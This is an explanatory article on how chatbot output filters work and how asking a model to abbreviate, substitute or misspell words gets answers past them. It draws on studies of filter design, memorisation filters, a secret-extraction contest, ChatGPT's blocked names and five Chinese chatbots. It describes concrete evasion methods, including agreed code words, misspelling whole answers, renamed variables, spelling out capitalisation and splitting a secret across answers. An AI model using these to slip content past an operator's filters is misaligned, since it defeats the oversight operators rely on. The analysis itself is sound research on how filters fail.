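# Word substitution and misspelling as a weakness of chatbot output filters

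## How chatbot answers are filtered, and what a changed word does to the filter

An output filter is a component outside a language model that checks the model's answer and can block it. Companies that run chatbots add these filters because training alone does not reliably prevent every unwanted answer. A user can ask the model to abbreviate, replace or misspell the words that the filter looks for. Substitution means replacing a word with an abbreviation or another word that the reader can decode. Misspelling means altering the letters of words throughout an answer while keeping it readable. In both cases, the reader may get the full meaning while the filter detects nothing to block. How often this happens depends mostly on what text the filter receives, which varies considerably between filters.

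### From the user's message to the screen

The user's message first goes to an input filter, which can block it before the model writes anything. If the message passes, the model writes an answer piece by piece, an output filter checks it, and the user sees what the filter lets through. Microsoft says its Azure OpenAI service works this way, with several classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories) checking both the prompt and the completion. Services that search the web before answering can also block at the search stage. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, traced the network traffic of five Chinese chatbots and found blocks at the input, search and output stages.

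An input filter cannot catch every unwanted answer, because some come from requests that look acceptable. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report on an output filter with openly available weights, lists several ways this happens: a conversation escalates slowly, a role-play drifts, or a web page the model has read contains an instruction the user never wrote. The report gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs, which only a check on the answer can catch.

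A block by a filter differs from a refusal, which comes from the model itself as a result of its training. The two can look the same on screen. When DeepSeek's chatbot blocked a message, Ablove and colleagues saw no warning and had to read the network traffic to tell the block from a refusal. The terminology is not settled either. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, separates three cases. If a classifier stops an answer midway, the response ends with a stop reason of "refusal", although this is strictly a block. If the input fails a validation check, the developer receives an error code. If the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text.

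The difference matters because a filter can block an answer even when the model has handled the request well. *FreoStream* (2026), which proposes a filter for partial answers, describes external filters blocking safe and helpful answers that the model could have given. Word substitution exploits the same separation between model and filter to get an answer past the filter. It changes only the text that reaches the filter, so it works only when the model answers instead of declining.

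### What each kind of output filter receives

A keyword filter blocks text containing listed words or combinations of words. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers one in its Bedrock service. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes an exact match that applies to both prompts and answers, and mentions profanity and the names of competitors or products as likely entries. A filter that lists combinations can allow two words separately but block them when they occur together. Earlier research that Ablove and colleagues cite found this kind of filtering on the messaging service WeChat. An operator can read the list and know in advance what the filter will block, but the filter only matches strings of letters and cannot recognize what they mean.

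An output-only classifier is a trained model that judges the answer without seeing the user's message. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built one at Anthropic by fine-tuning a language model and adding a layer that gives a score after every token, a token being the word or word fragment in which models read and write. The score is a probability,

p(harmful | t₁, …, tₖ),

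where t₁ to tₖ are the tokens of the answer so far and "harmful" refers to the answer as a whole, including the part still to come. When the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. The researchers also added translated and paraphrased versions of their examples to the training data. A classifier with this kind of training can recognise a subject in wordings that no list contains, which is its main advantage over a keyword filter.

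An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the conversation that produced it. In the version that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, developed at the same company, the classifier first assesses the prompt by itself and then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes them, each batch in the context of everything before it. *HaloGuard 2.0* also reads the prompt along with the answer, and its formula differs from the one above by a single symbol:

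p(unsafe | x, r₁, …, rₖ),

with r₁ to rₖ for the answer so far and x for the user's prompt. Lenin and colleagues justify the x with the sentence "Sure, here is the recipe". Nobody can say whether that sentence is harmful without knowing what the user asked for.

A classifier that sees the prompt, however, can learn to judge the prompt and ignore the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. A guard that they had trained on data of the usual kind handled 13.9% of the pairs correctly. The training data explain much of this. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers in the first training set, only 3,122 had any safe text before the harm began, so a classifier could do well in training by judging the prompt alone. The developers then trained the guard on 106,043 further answers built around these failures. This raised its average F1 score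 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6. It also removed 38% of the false positives, the harmless texts that the filter blocks. These are the developers' own figures, but they are a reason for caution about exchange classifiers, because a filter that receives both the prompt and the answer may not use both well.

### Deciding before the answer is complete

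Most chatbots stream their answers, so the user reads the beginning while the model is still writing the rest. This creates a problem for a filter that judges only complete answers. According to Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, the service can hold the answer back until the check is finished, which makes the user wait, or show the text at once and risk the user reading the unsafe part before the check is finished. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes the same two options and notes that a service that shows text at once may have to withdraw it from the screen.

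The usual compromise is to buffer the answer. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which the service holds back each chunk of the answer until it has been scanned, which causes some delay. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), the filter runs every 50 characters unless the customer sets another interval, so a chunk may contain less than one sentence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, argue for checking whole sentences instead. A filter that runs after every token mostly checks fragments, and one that runs only on the full answer is too late to prevent anything. Their system runs at the end of each sentence. While it checks one sentence, the model writes the next into a hidden buffer, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. Across five benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first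 two sentences. It also flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point before their end, and 15.20% on one of the benchmarks.

Those false alarms occur partly because an unfinished text can continue in different ways. Lenin and colleagues give the opening "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which may lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. So besides making the ordinary errors of any classifier, a streaming filter can stop an answer that would have stayed safe, or stop an unsafe one only after the user has seen the harmful part. To balance these risks, their filter stops the answer if a single token scores at least 0.975 or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold lets the filter act on a harmful answer of one or two tokens, while the lower one catches gradual drift without reacting to an isolated spike.

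A filter can also act early by predicting how an answer will continue. Kavumba and colleagues had four models continue each partial answer four times, scored the finished versions with a safety judge, and trained their filter to predict the average score. On 813 unsafe answers, its largest version intervened by the end of the sentence in which the harm began in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9% altogether. Sharma and colleagues also train their classifier to predict the label of the full answer from its beginning, and they note that the system cannot reverse a decision to stop.

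A changed word probably makes it harder for a filter to judge an answer early, although none of these figures measures that effect. An unfamiliar abbreviation in the first sentence may become clear only from a detail in the fourth, after the first sentence is already on the screen.

### How the model came to do the respelling

People on Chinese platforms have long respelled or renamed words to get past keyword filters. For example, they write "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Four of the chatbots that Ablove and colleagues tested blocked a question about what that phrase means. With a chatbot, the model does the respelling, which is new.

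This relies on zero-shot instruction following, which means carrying out an instruction from its description alone, with no worked examples in the prompt. Early large language models were not good at it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did much worse on tasks such as reading comprehension when the prompt contained no examples than when it contained a few. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested whether further training could close this gap. They took a Google model with 137 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text, and gathered 62 existing datasets in twelve groups, including translation, sentiment analysis and question answering. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that put the task into words, such as a request to translate a given sentence into French. Some templates reversed the task, for example by asking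 the model to write a film review instead of identifying the sentiment of one. They called training on this mixture instruction tuning.

To test the model on an unseen type of task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers first removed every dataset of that type from the training mixture. The tuned model still beat GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples. When the researchers trained on the same tasks without the instructions, performance on unseen tasks was substantially worse, which suggests that the model had learned something about instructions in general and had not merely gained from practice on many tasks.

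The effect of instruction tuning also depended on model size. It improved performance on unseen tasks in models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it in those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have used up all the capacity of the small models. That threshold comes from one training recipe in 2021, and developers now tune much smaller models to follow instructions. Yu and colleagues, for example, built their filter on one with 4 billion parameters.

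A user can ask a chatbot in one sentence to write one word in place of another, and the model can do it without being trained on that particular pair of words. Ablove and colleagues say their tests of output filters relied on this ability. It is hard to see how a developer could remove it, since the chatbot uses the same ability when a user asks for plainer vocabulary, British spelling or a recipe with abbreviated measures.

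### A recipe bot that may not name pineapple

Suppose a supermarket runs a recipe bot and, for commercial reasons, wants no pineapple recipes. The model has not been trained to avoid the subject, so only the filters enforce the rule. A user describes a spiky yellow fruit with a tuft of leaves, asks for a salad made with it, and asks the bot to write "PA" in place of the fruit's name. The bot answers: "Cut the top and base off the PA, slice away the skin, remove the core and dice the rest. Add mango and lime." A second user makes the same request but asks the bot to write "apple" instead of "PA".

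| Output filter | What it receives | Answer with "PA" | Answer with "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter listing "pineapple" | The answer, compared with the list | Passes | Passes |
| Output-only classifier | The answer | May be stopped | Probably passes |
| Exchange classifier | The conversation and the answer | Likely to be stopped | Likely to be stopped |

The keyword filter misses both answers because neither contains the listed string. If the supermarket added "PA" to the list, the filter would block a harmless recipe for a pie from Lancaster, PA, and the next user would pick other letters. Adding "apple" would block the supermarket's apple recipes.

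Whether an output-only classifier catches a disguised answer depends on the clues in the rest of the text. A person who saw only the "PA" recipe could guess the fruit from the references to its top, base and core and from the mango and lime used with it, and a well-trained classifier might do so too. Cunningham and colleagues observe that many disguised answers are intelligible without the user's message. The "apple" version is harder to catch because it reads as a slightly odd apple salad, with no sign that a word has changed. When an answer is streamed, early checks also have fewer clues to use. With a check every 50 characters, the first would fall in the middle of the word "skin", before the core, the mango or the lime had appeared.

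The exchange classifier receives the user's description of the fruit and the agreement about its name along with the answer, so it can decode "PA" or "apple" without guessing. Cunningham and colleagues say more generally that substitutions that evade an output-only classifier are easier to identify when the input is included. The exchange classifier can still fail if it doesn't connect the agreement with the answer. And if it has learned to judge the prompt alone, it will block these two recipes and also a third answer, in which the bot says it has no recipes for that fruit and suggests mango.

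An input filter could also catch the exchange, before the model writes any recipe. A keyword list would not help, because the user never typed "pineapple". Sharma and colleagues paired their output-only classifier with an input classifier, which they trained to block attempts to set up coded communication and requests for answers that nobody could understand without seeing the request. Such a filter could block the request for "PA" if it could distinguish it from a request to write "tbsp" for tablespoon.

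## Filters that guard an exact string: copied text, secrets and blocked names

The supermarket's keyword filter searches each answer for one stored string. Chinese chat services use the same check for political terms, and companies elsewhere use it to guard passwords, personal names and text that a model might copy from its training data. With s for the stored string and a for the answer, the rule is

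block a if a contains s.

A computer can apply this rule without error. If the filter works as written, no answer containing s reaches the user, and anyone can confirm this by searching the answers that passed. A classifier cannot provide that certainty. But the rule blocks only the string, and the operator usually cares about the information in it. The filter is therefore less useful the more easily the model can write the same information with different letters.

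### Copied text

Language models memorise parts of their training data and sometimes reproduce long passages, which can expose personal details or infringe copyright. GitHub's Copilot, which completes programmers' code, lets users block suggestions that match public code. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) examined this filter, whose exact method GitHub had not published, and found that it blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with a training example.

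To find out what such a filter could achieve at best, the researchers built a stricter one, which they call MemFree. It works while the model is writing. Each time the model proposes a token tₖ, MemFree takes the sequence of ten tokens that ends with it,

(tₖ₋₉, …, tₖ),

and looks for it in a list of sequences from the training data. If the sequence is on the list, MemFree sets the probability of tₖ to zero and the model picks another token. Earlier sequences need no second look, because they have already passed.

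The list covers some 800 gigabytes of text but has to be quick to search, so Ippolito and colleagues stored it in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored entry but occasionally matches one that was never stored. They also left out rare sequences, since models mostly memorise text that occurs many times. This reduced the list to 1.6 gigabytes, whereas a list of every ten-token sequence in the data would take up 40.5. The guarantee therefore covers only the sequences on the list, not the whole training set.

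A nursery rhyme shows how a near-copy can still pass the filter. Suppose the filter checks four words at a time, its list holds every four-word sequence in "Mary had a little lamb, its fleece was white as snow", and the model has memorised the rhyme. After "Mary had a", the word "little" would complete a listed sequence, so the model outputs its next most likely word, perhaps "small". The next three words, "lamb, its fleece", pass because every four-word sequence that ends in one of them also contains "small". Then "was" would complete the listed sequence "lamb, its fleece was", so the model writes "is". The final text, "Mary had a small lamb, its fleece is white as snow", contains no listed sequence, but readers will still recognise the rhyme. When the filter checks ten tokens at a time, changing one token in ten is enough.

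Ippolito and colleagues observed this in practice when they tested four openly available models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, whose training data they could search. They gave each model 50 tokens of a training passage, let it write the next 50, and compared the result with the original using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between two texts. MemFree helped considerably, keeping the score near 0.6 at every model size, whereas larger models produced closer copies without it. But some answers were still close copies because the filter had changed only a few tokens. In 0.16% of cases, MemFree raised the score by more than 0.1.

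The researchers also estimated how much copying an exact check misses when nothing interferes with the model. They repeated an earlier experiment that had counted only exact copies, but counted an answer as memorised if its BLEU score against the original exceeded 0.75. In the worst case they found twice as many memorised answers, so an exact filter would have missed half of them. They chose the threshold by reading examples, and they warn that it may count too many answers or too few.

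Near-copies also got past Copilot's filter. When the researchers prompted Copilot with text that is very common in public code, it sometimes continued with the original text but with different capitals, small errors or changed spacing. The researchers call this cheating, though it requires no intention. If a filter blocks only the exact continuation, the model can still produce near-copies, which were already likely outputs.

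A user can also cause this change. When the researchers entered the opening of a famous function from the computer game *Quake* in its original form, Copilot stopped. When they gave the opening French variable names, Copilot reproduced the rest from memory with French names, and the filter no longer found a match. The researchers also prompted GPT-3 and Google's PaLM with extracts from speeches, licences, novels and song lyrics. Both models often continued the memorised text when the extract was entirely in lower case or had doubled spaces, though capitals worked less well.

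These results are from 2022, and the researchers sent their paper to GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it, so Copilot's filter may have changed since. But the weakness they describe comes from the rule and would affect any filter that compares sequences exactly. Developers can reduce copying by removing duplicates from the training data, but this does not guarantee that a model memorises nothing. Differentially private training does give a guarantee, by setting a mathematical limit on how much a model can learn from any single example, but it makes the model worse.

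### A secret of six characters

A single short string should be much easier to guard than a whole training set. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that tested this at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. The organisers placed six random letters and digits in a model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation begins. Some teams tried to keep the model from revealing the characters, and others tried to extract them.

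A defending team could add its own instructions to the system prompt, write a filter in Python, and use a language model as a second filter to edit or censor the answer. Each part was limited to 512 characters. The Python filter received the conversation, the answer and the secret itself, so it could search for the exact string. The teams defended two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the largest version of Meta's Llama 2. The organisers checked every defence on ordinary test questions and rejected those that made the model less useful, because a chatbot could otherwise protect its secret by refusing to answer anything. They also banned defences that made the secret inaccessible to the model.

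The attackers first practised on each defence as often as they liked, with random secrets. In the scored phase, the secret was fixed and they had ten guesses. A team that guessed correctly earned 1,050 points minus 50 for each chat it had opened with that defence, plus a bonus if it was among the first. Each successful team also reduced the defence's value for everyone by 15%.

163 teams registered. The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 submitted defences, and attackers held 137,063 chats with them. Every defence failed at least once, and 35 of the 65 attacking teams extracted at least one secret. Only 4% of the chats, including practice chats, succeeded, but this low rate is little reassurance because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

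All three winning defences checked for more than an exact match. Team Hestia's filter slid a window along the answer and looked for anything close to the secret, such as a version with a character missing. Team RSLLM's filter also looked for the secret spelled out letter by letter, and team WreckTheLine's looked for it in common encodings. All three teams put false secrets in the system prompt as decoys, so that an attacker who extracted a string could not be sure it was the right one.

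Hestia and RSLLM also tried to remove information from the answer. The secret was case-sensitive, so their filters changed the capitalisation of the whole answer, and in most cases a language model then restored normal spelling. An attacker who obtained six letters without their case would have ten guesses at 2⁶ = 64 possibilities. The idea is clever because the filter doesn't have to recognise a disguised secret. The winning attackers got around it by having the model state in words whether each character was a capital.

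The filters sometimes helped the attackers. Some defences reacted differently when an answer contained the true secret, which let attackers confirm a guess without using one of their ten attempts. Because exact matching is always right about the string, anyone who can see the filter's reaction can use it to check a guess.

Hestia noticed that six of the seven best defences ran on Llama 2, although GPT-3.5 was much better at following instructions. According to the team, it was harder to get GPT-3.5 to reveal the secret, but when it did, it could follow complicated instructions for encoding it. Llama 2 revealed the secret more easily, but usually altered it only slightly, so a filter could catch it. Different teams wrote the defences, so the ranking is not a controlled experiment. Still, it fits the role of instruction following described earlier and suggests that the same output filter can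 be less effective with a more capable model.

Attackers could also spread a secret over several answers. A filter that checks one answer at a time cannot find a string split this way. About 15% of the successful chats contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with about 6% of the unsuccessful ones. Not all of these longer chats split the secret, because attackers also used harmless opening questions to make the model more cooperative. WreckTheLine suggested that future filters search for pieces across several answers. Even that would fail in the rare cases where attackers extracted the secret over separate chats, for instance one character in each.

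Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that attackers are likely to evade filters, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works and the operator cannot update the filter constantly. They connect this with a more general argument that a user can rebuild a forbidden string from permitted ones. They expect filtering to be harder still when the filter has to recognise an idea, such as misinformation, rather than a known string.

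The contest favoured the attackers in some ways, since they had unlimited practice against tiny filters and models from 2023. A company could write a longer filter and suspend accounts that probe it. But the defenders knew exactly which six characters to protect, which few operators do, and they still lost every secret at least once. Outside the contest, the safest course is to keep the secret out of the system prompt, which the contest's rules forbade.

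### Names that stopped ChatGPT

At the start of December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reported that it displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, so users had to open a new one. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

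The reports suggest that an output filter was responsible. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes its director, Zittrain, as saying that ChatGPT broke down on questions "for which my name is the answer". Such a question need not contain the name, so a check of the user's message could miss it. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the error also occurred when a user typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. The name was disguised in the request but would have appeared in its normal order in the answer.

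The filter also seems to have matched only the exact name. According to ZME Science, ChatGPT wrote freely about "David de Rothschild", a banking heir whose full name is David Mayer de Rothschild, but crashed when it began to write "David Mayer". Many users had assumed that he was behind the block, which he denied. If the filter had been meant to keep information about him out of ChatGPT's answers, users could have got around it by leaving out his middle name.

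In a statement to *The Guardian*, which ZME Science reproduces, OpenAI said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". In a second statement, which Mind Matters quotes from TechCrunch, OpenAI attributed the error to internal privacy tools and said ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. By Tuesday 3 December the block on "David Mayer" was gone, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found the other five names still blocked. OpenAI did not answer the newspaper's questions about the cause.

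The reasons these names were on the list are partly inferred. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened in 2023 to sue OpenAI for defamation over false statements about him, and about a month later a Techdirt reader noticed that ChatGPT broke on his name. Turley, a law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about how to have OpenAI delete personal data. Techdirt concludes that OpenAI blocked names to avoid legal trouble, which fits the timing of Hood's case well but explains the others less well. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. Zittrain had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block, and nobody seemed to know why Faber was on the list.

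If the purpose was to prevent false statements about these people, matching the exact name was a poor way to do it. The filter blocked every true sentence containing the name, but it could let through the same false claim if the answer identified the person by his job.

The block also affected people who had nothing to do with any complaint. Entrepreneur reported that after the fix, ChatGPT itself described "David Mayer" as a relatively common name. Futurism mentions a user who entered "David Mayer" as their own name in ChatGPT's settings, but the chatbot would not acknowledge it. Anyone with that name who asked for a job application with a signature would presumably have had the chat cut off. Entrepreneur also cites a concern from the technology site Ars Technica that blocked names gave attackers a new way to interfere with the chatbot, presumably by planting a name in a text that ChatGPT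 would then repeat.

One David Mayer had already suffered from this kind of mistake. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?* describes a theatre professor in Manchester who spent his last years dealing with the consequences of a terrorist watch list, because a Chechen rebel on the list had once used "David Mayer" as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the professor's case had anything to do with ChatGPT's block. Either way, both the watch list and the chatbot treated a name that many people share as if it identified one of them.

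OpenAI's current rules for such complaints require judgements that a list of blocked names cannot capture. Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, applicants prove their identity and point to chats that contain the information. The company then weighs factors such as the information's accuracy, age and sensitivity, and the person's role in public life. It might remove an old conviction from answers but leave the same person's professional record. A filter that blocks the person's name would block both, and it cannot tell which David Mayer an answer is about. The policy does not describe how OpenAI enforces an approved removal.

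### Looser matching and its false positives

One remedy for near-copies and misspellings is to block strings that resemble s as well as s itself. A common measure of resemblance is edit distance, the smallest number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. The rule becomes

block a if a contains some string w with d(w, s) ≤ k,

where d is the edit distance and k is the largest difference the filter tolerates. Setting k to 0 gives the exact match again. A computer can still apply the rule without error, but the operator now has to choose k, and each increase blocks more harmless text.

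How much more harmless text a near-match filter blocks depends on which strings are close to s. A random secret has few neighbours that occur in ordinary writing. If its six characters come from the 62 letters and digits, counting capitals separately, then only 6 × 61 = 366 of the 62⁶ (about 57 billion) possible strings differ from it by one replaced character. Hestia's filter could therefore look for near matches with little risk of blocking harmless text. A name is more likely to have neighbours that are also names. "David Meyer", "David Maher" and "David Mayor" are each one letter away from "David Mayer", so a filter with k = 1 would have stopped ChatGPT for them too.

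The designer of an exact filter must still decide whether to block the string when it appears inside a longer word. In 1996, AOL's profanity filter prevented people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. A filter that matches only whole words avoids this problem, but a user can get past it by having the model join the blocked word to another.

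To filter copied text, the operator has to choose how long a sequence to match. According to Ippolito and colleagues, short sequences would block many common phrases, while long ones would let copied passages through. Even matching ten tokens blocks some common phrases, although the researchers report no loss in the model's performance on other tasks. They are more doubtful about blocking every answer above their BLEU threshold of 0.75, which they say could produce many false positives. Plagiarism detection tools, which already look for reworded passages, might offer a better measure, but the researchers expect each new definition of copying to lead to new ways around it. They also say memorised text is hard to separate from the ordinary knowledge a chatbot is supposed to have.

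Looser matching works best against small changes of spelling. It helps much less with abbreviations, because readers understand them by agreement or from context, not by their resemblance to the original word. Ignoring capitals, the recipe bot's "PA" is seven deletions away from "pineapple", while "pie" is six away and "apple" four. A filter loose enough to catch "PA" would therefore also block "apple" and "pie".

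## Five Chinese chatbots asked to abbreviate or misspell their answers

Chinese chatbot companies have less choice than most over how strict to make their filters, because the law forbids whole subjects. Ablove and colleagues, who presented their study at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, recorded where five of these chatbots blocked questions and answers. They then asked the chatbots to replace or misspell sensitive words, and every blocked question eventually produced an answer that passed the filters. The blocking measurements are detailed, but the evasion test is harder to interpret because some of its success may have come from trying more than once.

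### What Chinese law requires of a chatbot's answers

In July 2023, Chinese central government regulators enacted the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which apply to public services. According to Zou and Zhang, the rules focus particularly on the safety of information content. Article 4, in a 2024 copy of the Chinese text, forbids services from generating content that incites subversion of the state, harms the country's image, undermines national unity or spreads false and harmful information, among other things. It includes no acceptable error rate.

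An earlier regulation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), covers "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated text, images and sound. Article 10 requires providers to review both what users enter and what the system produces, by either technical or manual means. Providers should also keep a database of features for identifying illegal and harmful information.

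The technical standards are more specific and do require a keyword list. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, was current when Ablove and colleagues ran their tests. Its "keyword library" must cover 17 risks. Eight come under violations of "socialist core values", such as separatism, terrorism and pornography, and nine are forms of discrimination. The library should contain at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each in the second. Those group minimums add up to only 2,500, so providers can decide how to distribute the rest. The library is compulsory, but its size is a recommendation, because the document uses "should" for provisions that cannot change the overall result of an assessment.

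The document requires "keywords, classification models, and other means" for checking what users enter. For answers, it describes keyword checks as one way of assessing a sample, but it does not require the keyword library to check every answer in a live chat. A newer national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It more explicitly requires providers of models that run on a user's own device to review the generated content with technologies such as keyword libraries. The figure of 10,000 entries is now in an appendix for reference.

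These rules give companies reasons to put a filter outside the model. Under the 2024 document, providers must test the model's raw answers on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. A model could therefore fail on 100 questions out of 1,000 and still pass, although Article 4 permits none of those answers. An external filter can block some of them, and it is easier to update than the model. The document recommends revising the keyword library at least once a week, and retraining a large model that often to avoid a few new phrases would hardly be practical.

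A provider also can't pass by blocking everything doubtful, because the same assessment includes questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, culture and history. The model may refuse at most 5% of these. To pass, the provider has to keep the model fairly open and catch the remaining forbidden answers in some other way.

Regulators also inspect the filter separately from the model. A filing guide from the Guangzhou city government, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, tells companies to submit their interception keywords along with test accounts, some with the additional moderation layer and some without. An official can then ask the same question with and without the filter. Checks can continue after launch. A Shanghai procurement document, *互联网新技术新应用安全评估专项*, calls for at least six rounds of support work that includes regular monitoring of generative AI services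 in operation.

ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* defines "censorship" as blocking that a government demands and backs with a threat of real consequences. It uses "content moderation" for blocking under a company's own rules. The Chinese filters are censorship by that definition. Ablove and colleagues cite reports that two Chinese sites had to stop operating because they offered generative AI without meeting the legal requirements.

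### How the researchers observed the blocks

The researchers tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. With three experts on information controls in China, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions. Each question had versions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, which made 240 queries. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they sent every query to every service five times with web search switched on, for a total of 6,000 tests.

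A program typed the queries into each service's web page with realistic pauses between keystrokes. It opened a new chat for every query so that earlier questions could not influence the answer, and it saved the text that appeared on the page. The researchers also decrypted and recorded the traffic between their browser and the service. By comparing the two records, they could see what the server had sent, what a user would have read, and at which stage a block had occurred.

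The two records sometimes differed greatly. When the researchers asked Qwen in English who the leader of China was, the server sent a short, ordinary answer that named Xi Jinping. The page displayed only an error message warning that the output might contain inappropriate content. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the text that reached the browser before an output block was on average nearly as long as a complete answer. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. Kimi's filter usually stopped the text earlier.

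This shows that the model itself would answer and that something outside it blocked the answer. The filters also acted late. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi sometimes displayed an answer briefly before replacing it with an error message, which is the streaming problem described earlier.

Refusals by the models themselves were less dependable. Of the 57 answers with a standard refusal wording, 36 came from DeepSeek. A query that drew such a refusal did so in only about three of its five runs on average, so a company that must keep certain statements out of every answer can't rely on this training. Answers to the same question also sometimes differed in how closely they followed the official line. Asked in simplified Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed, Qwen described his removal as a normal rotation of officials in one run and cited the official explanation and reports of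 an extramarital affair in the other four.

### Which questions the filters blocked

The five services differed widely in how much they blocked.

| Service | Queries blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common place of a block |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | Output |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | Output |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | Output |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Input |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Input |

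When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at the input stage, it did so in all five runs. Qwen, for example, blocked 33 queries at this stage, for a total of 165 blocks. Baidu-Chat was the exception, blocking only one query at the input, and only once. It more often stopped just before the search, which the researchers treat as similar because no answer exists at that point. It did this 38 times across 10 queries, out of a possible 50.

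Output blocks varied much more between runs. Ablove and colleagues count 349 output-blocked queries, but only 29 of these (about 8%) had their output blocked in all five runs. Since there were only 240 queries, they must have counted a query once for each service that blocked its answer.

Some of this variation would occur even with a perfectly consistent filter. If a user asks the supermarket's recipe bot for a tropical fruit salad five times, and the bot uses pineapple in three of the recipes, a keyword filter that lists "pineapple" will block those three and pass the other two. The filter applies the same rule each time, but to different answers. The questions whose answers were blocked most reliably fit this explanation. An answer to "Who is the leader of China?" almost has to include Xi's name, and DeepSeek's output filter blocked it in at least four of five runs in every language. Baidu-Chat's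 filter did the same with a question about sources of tension between China and the United States, which the model tended to answer by citing territorial disputes in the South China Sea.

Differences in when the models searched probably added to the variation. Excluding input blocks, DeepSeek answered 88.3% of the time when it skipped the search but only 22.4% when it completed one. Kimi's rate fell less, from 90.9% without a search to 67% with one. Search results may bring more sensitive names and details into an answer. But DeepSeek may also have searched mainly for questions that were already more sensitive, so these figures alone don't show that searching caused the blocks. Baidu-Chat answered more often after a search (65%) than when it planned a search and then abandoned it (2.2%).

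Some of the study's counts are inconsistent. It reports 29 queries with an output block in every run, but the totals for individual services add up to 32. The text also attributes 396 output blocks on Baidu-Chat to 82 queries, but the maximum possible is 341, because Baidu-Chat blocked 13 of those queries in all five runs and the other 69 at most four times each (13 × 5 + 69 × 4). For DeepSeek, the text gives 143 input blocks on 70 queries, but the percentages imply that 143 is the number of output blocks. These errors do not affect the large difference between input and output blocks, but they limit what one can calculate for each service.

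### Asking the models to change the words

The researchers next tried to get the blocked queries past the filters. They tested 41 distinct queries that had triggered an input block and 197 that had triggered an output block.

Every query that a service stopped at the input or just before the search contained at least one word or combination of words that triggered the input filter on its own. When the researchers slightly changed the spelling of those words in English or replaced them with similar-sounding words in Chinese, all the queries passed.

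The output filters required a different approach, because the user doesn't write the answer. The experts suggested sensitive words likely to appear in the answer, and the researchers asked the model to replace them with particular substitutes. Where substitution was not possible, they told the model to misspell every word. Misspelling everything avoids having to guess which words the filter lists, but it makes the whole answer harder to read, whereas substitution affects only a few words.

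A request to replace a word usually has to mention that word, so the request can trigger the input filter. The researchers found that 36% of their final queries contained at least one word that an input filter also blocked, so they disguised such words in the request as well. In their published examples for Baidu-Chat and DeepSeek, the question contains an altered name or place, and the model alters its answer as instructed. The input filter failed to block the question, and the output filter failed to block the answer.

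The overlap suggests that the input and output filters share part of a list. But the other 64% of the final queries contained no word that the input filter blocked, even though the answers to their original versions had triggered an output block. The study does not establish why. The output filters may use longer lists or combinations of words, or they may include a trained classifier. The experts also may not always have guessed which words caused the block.

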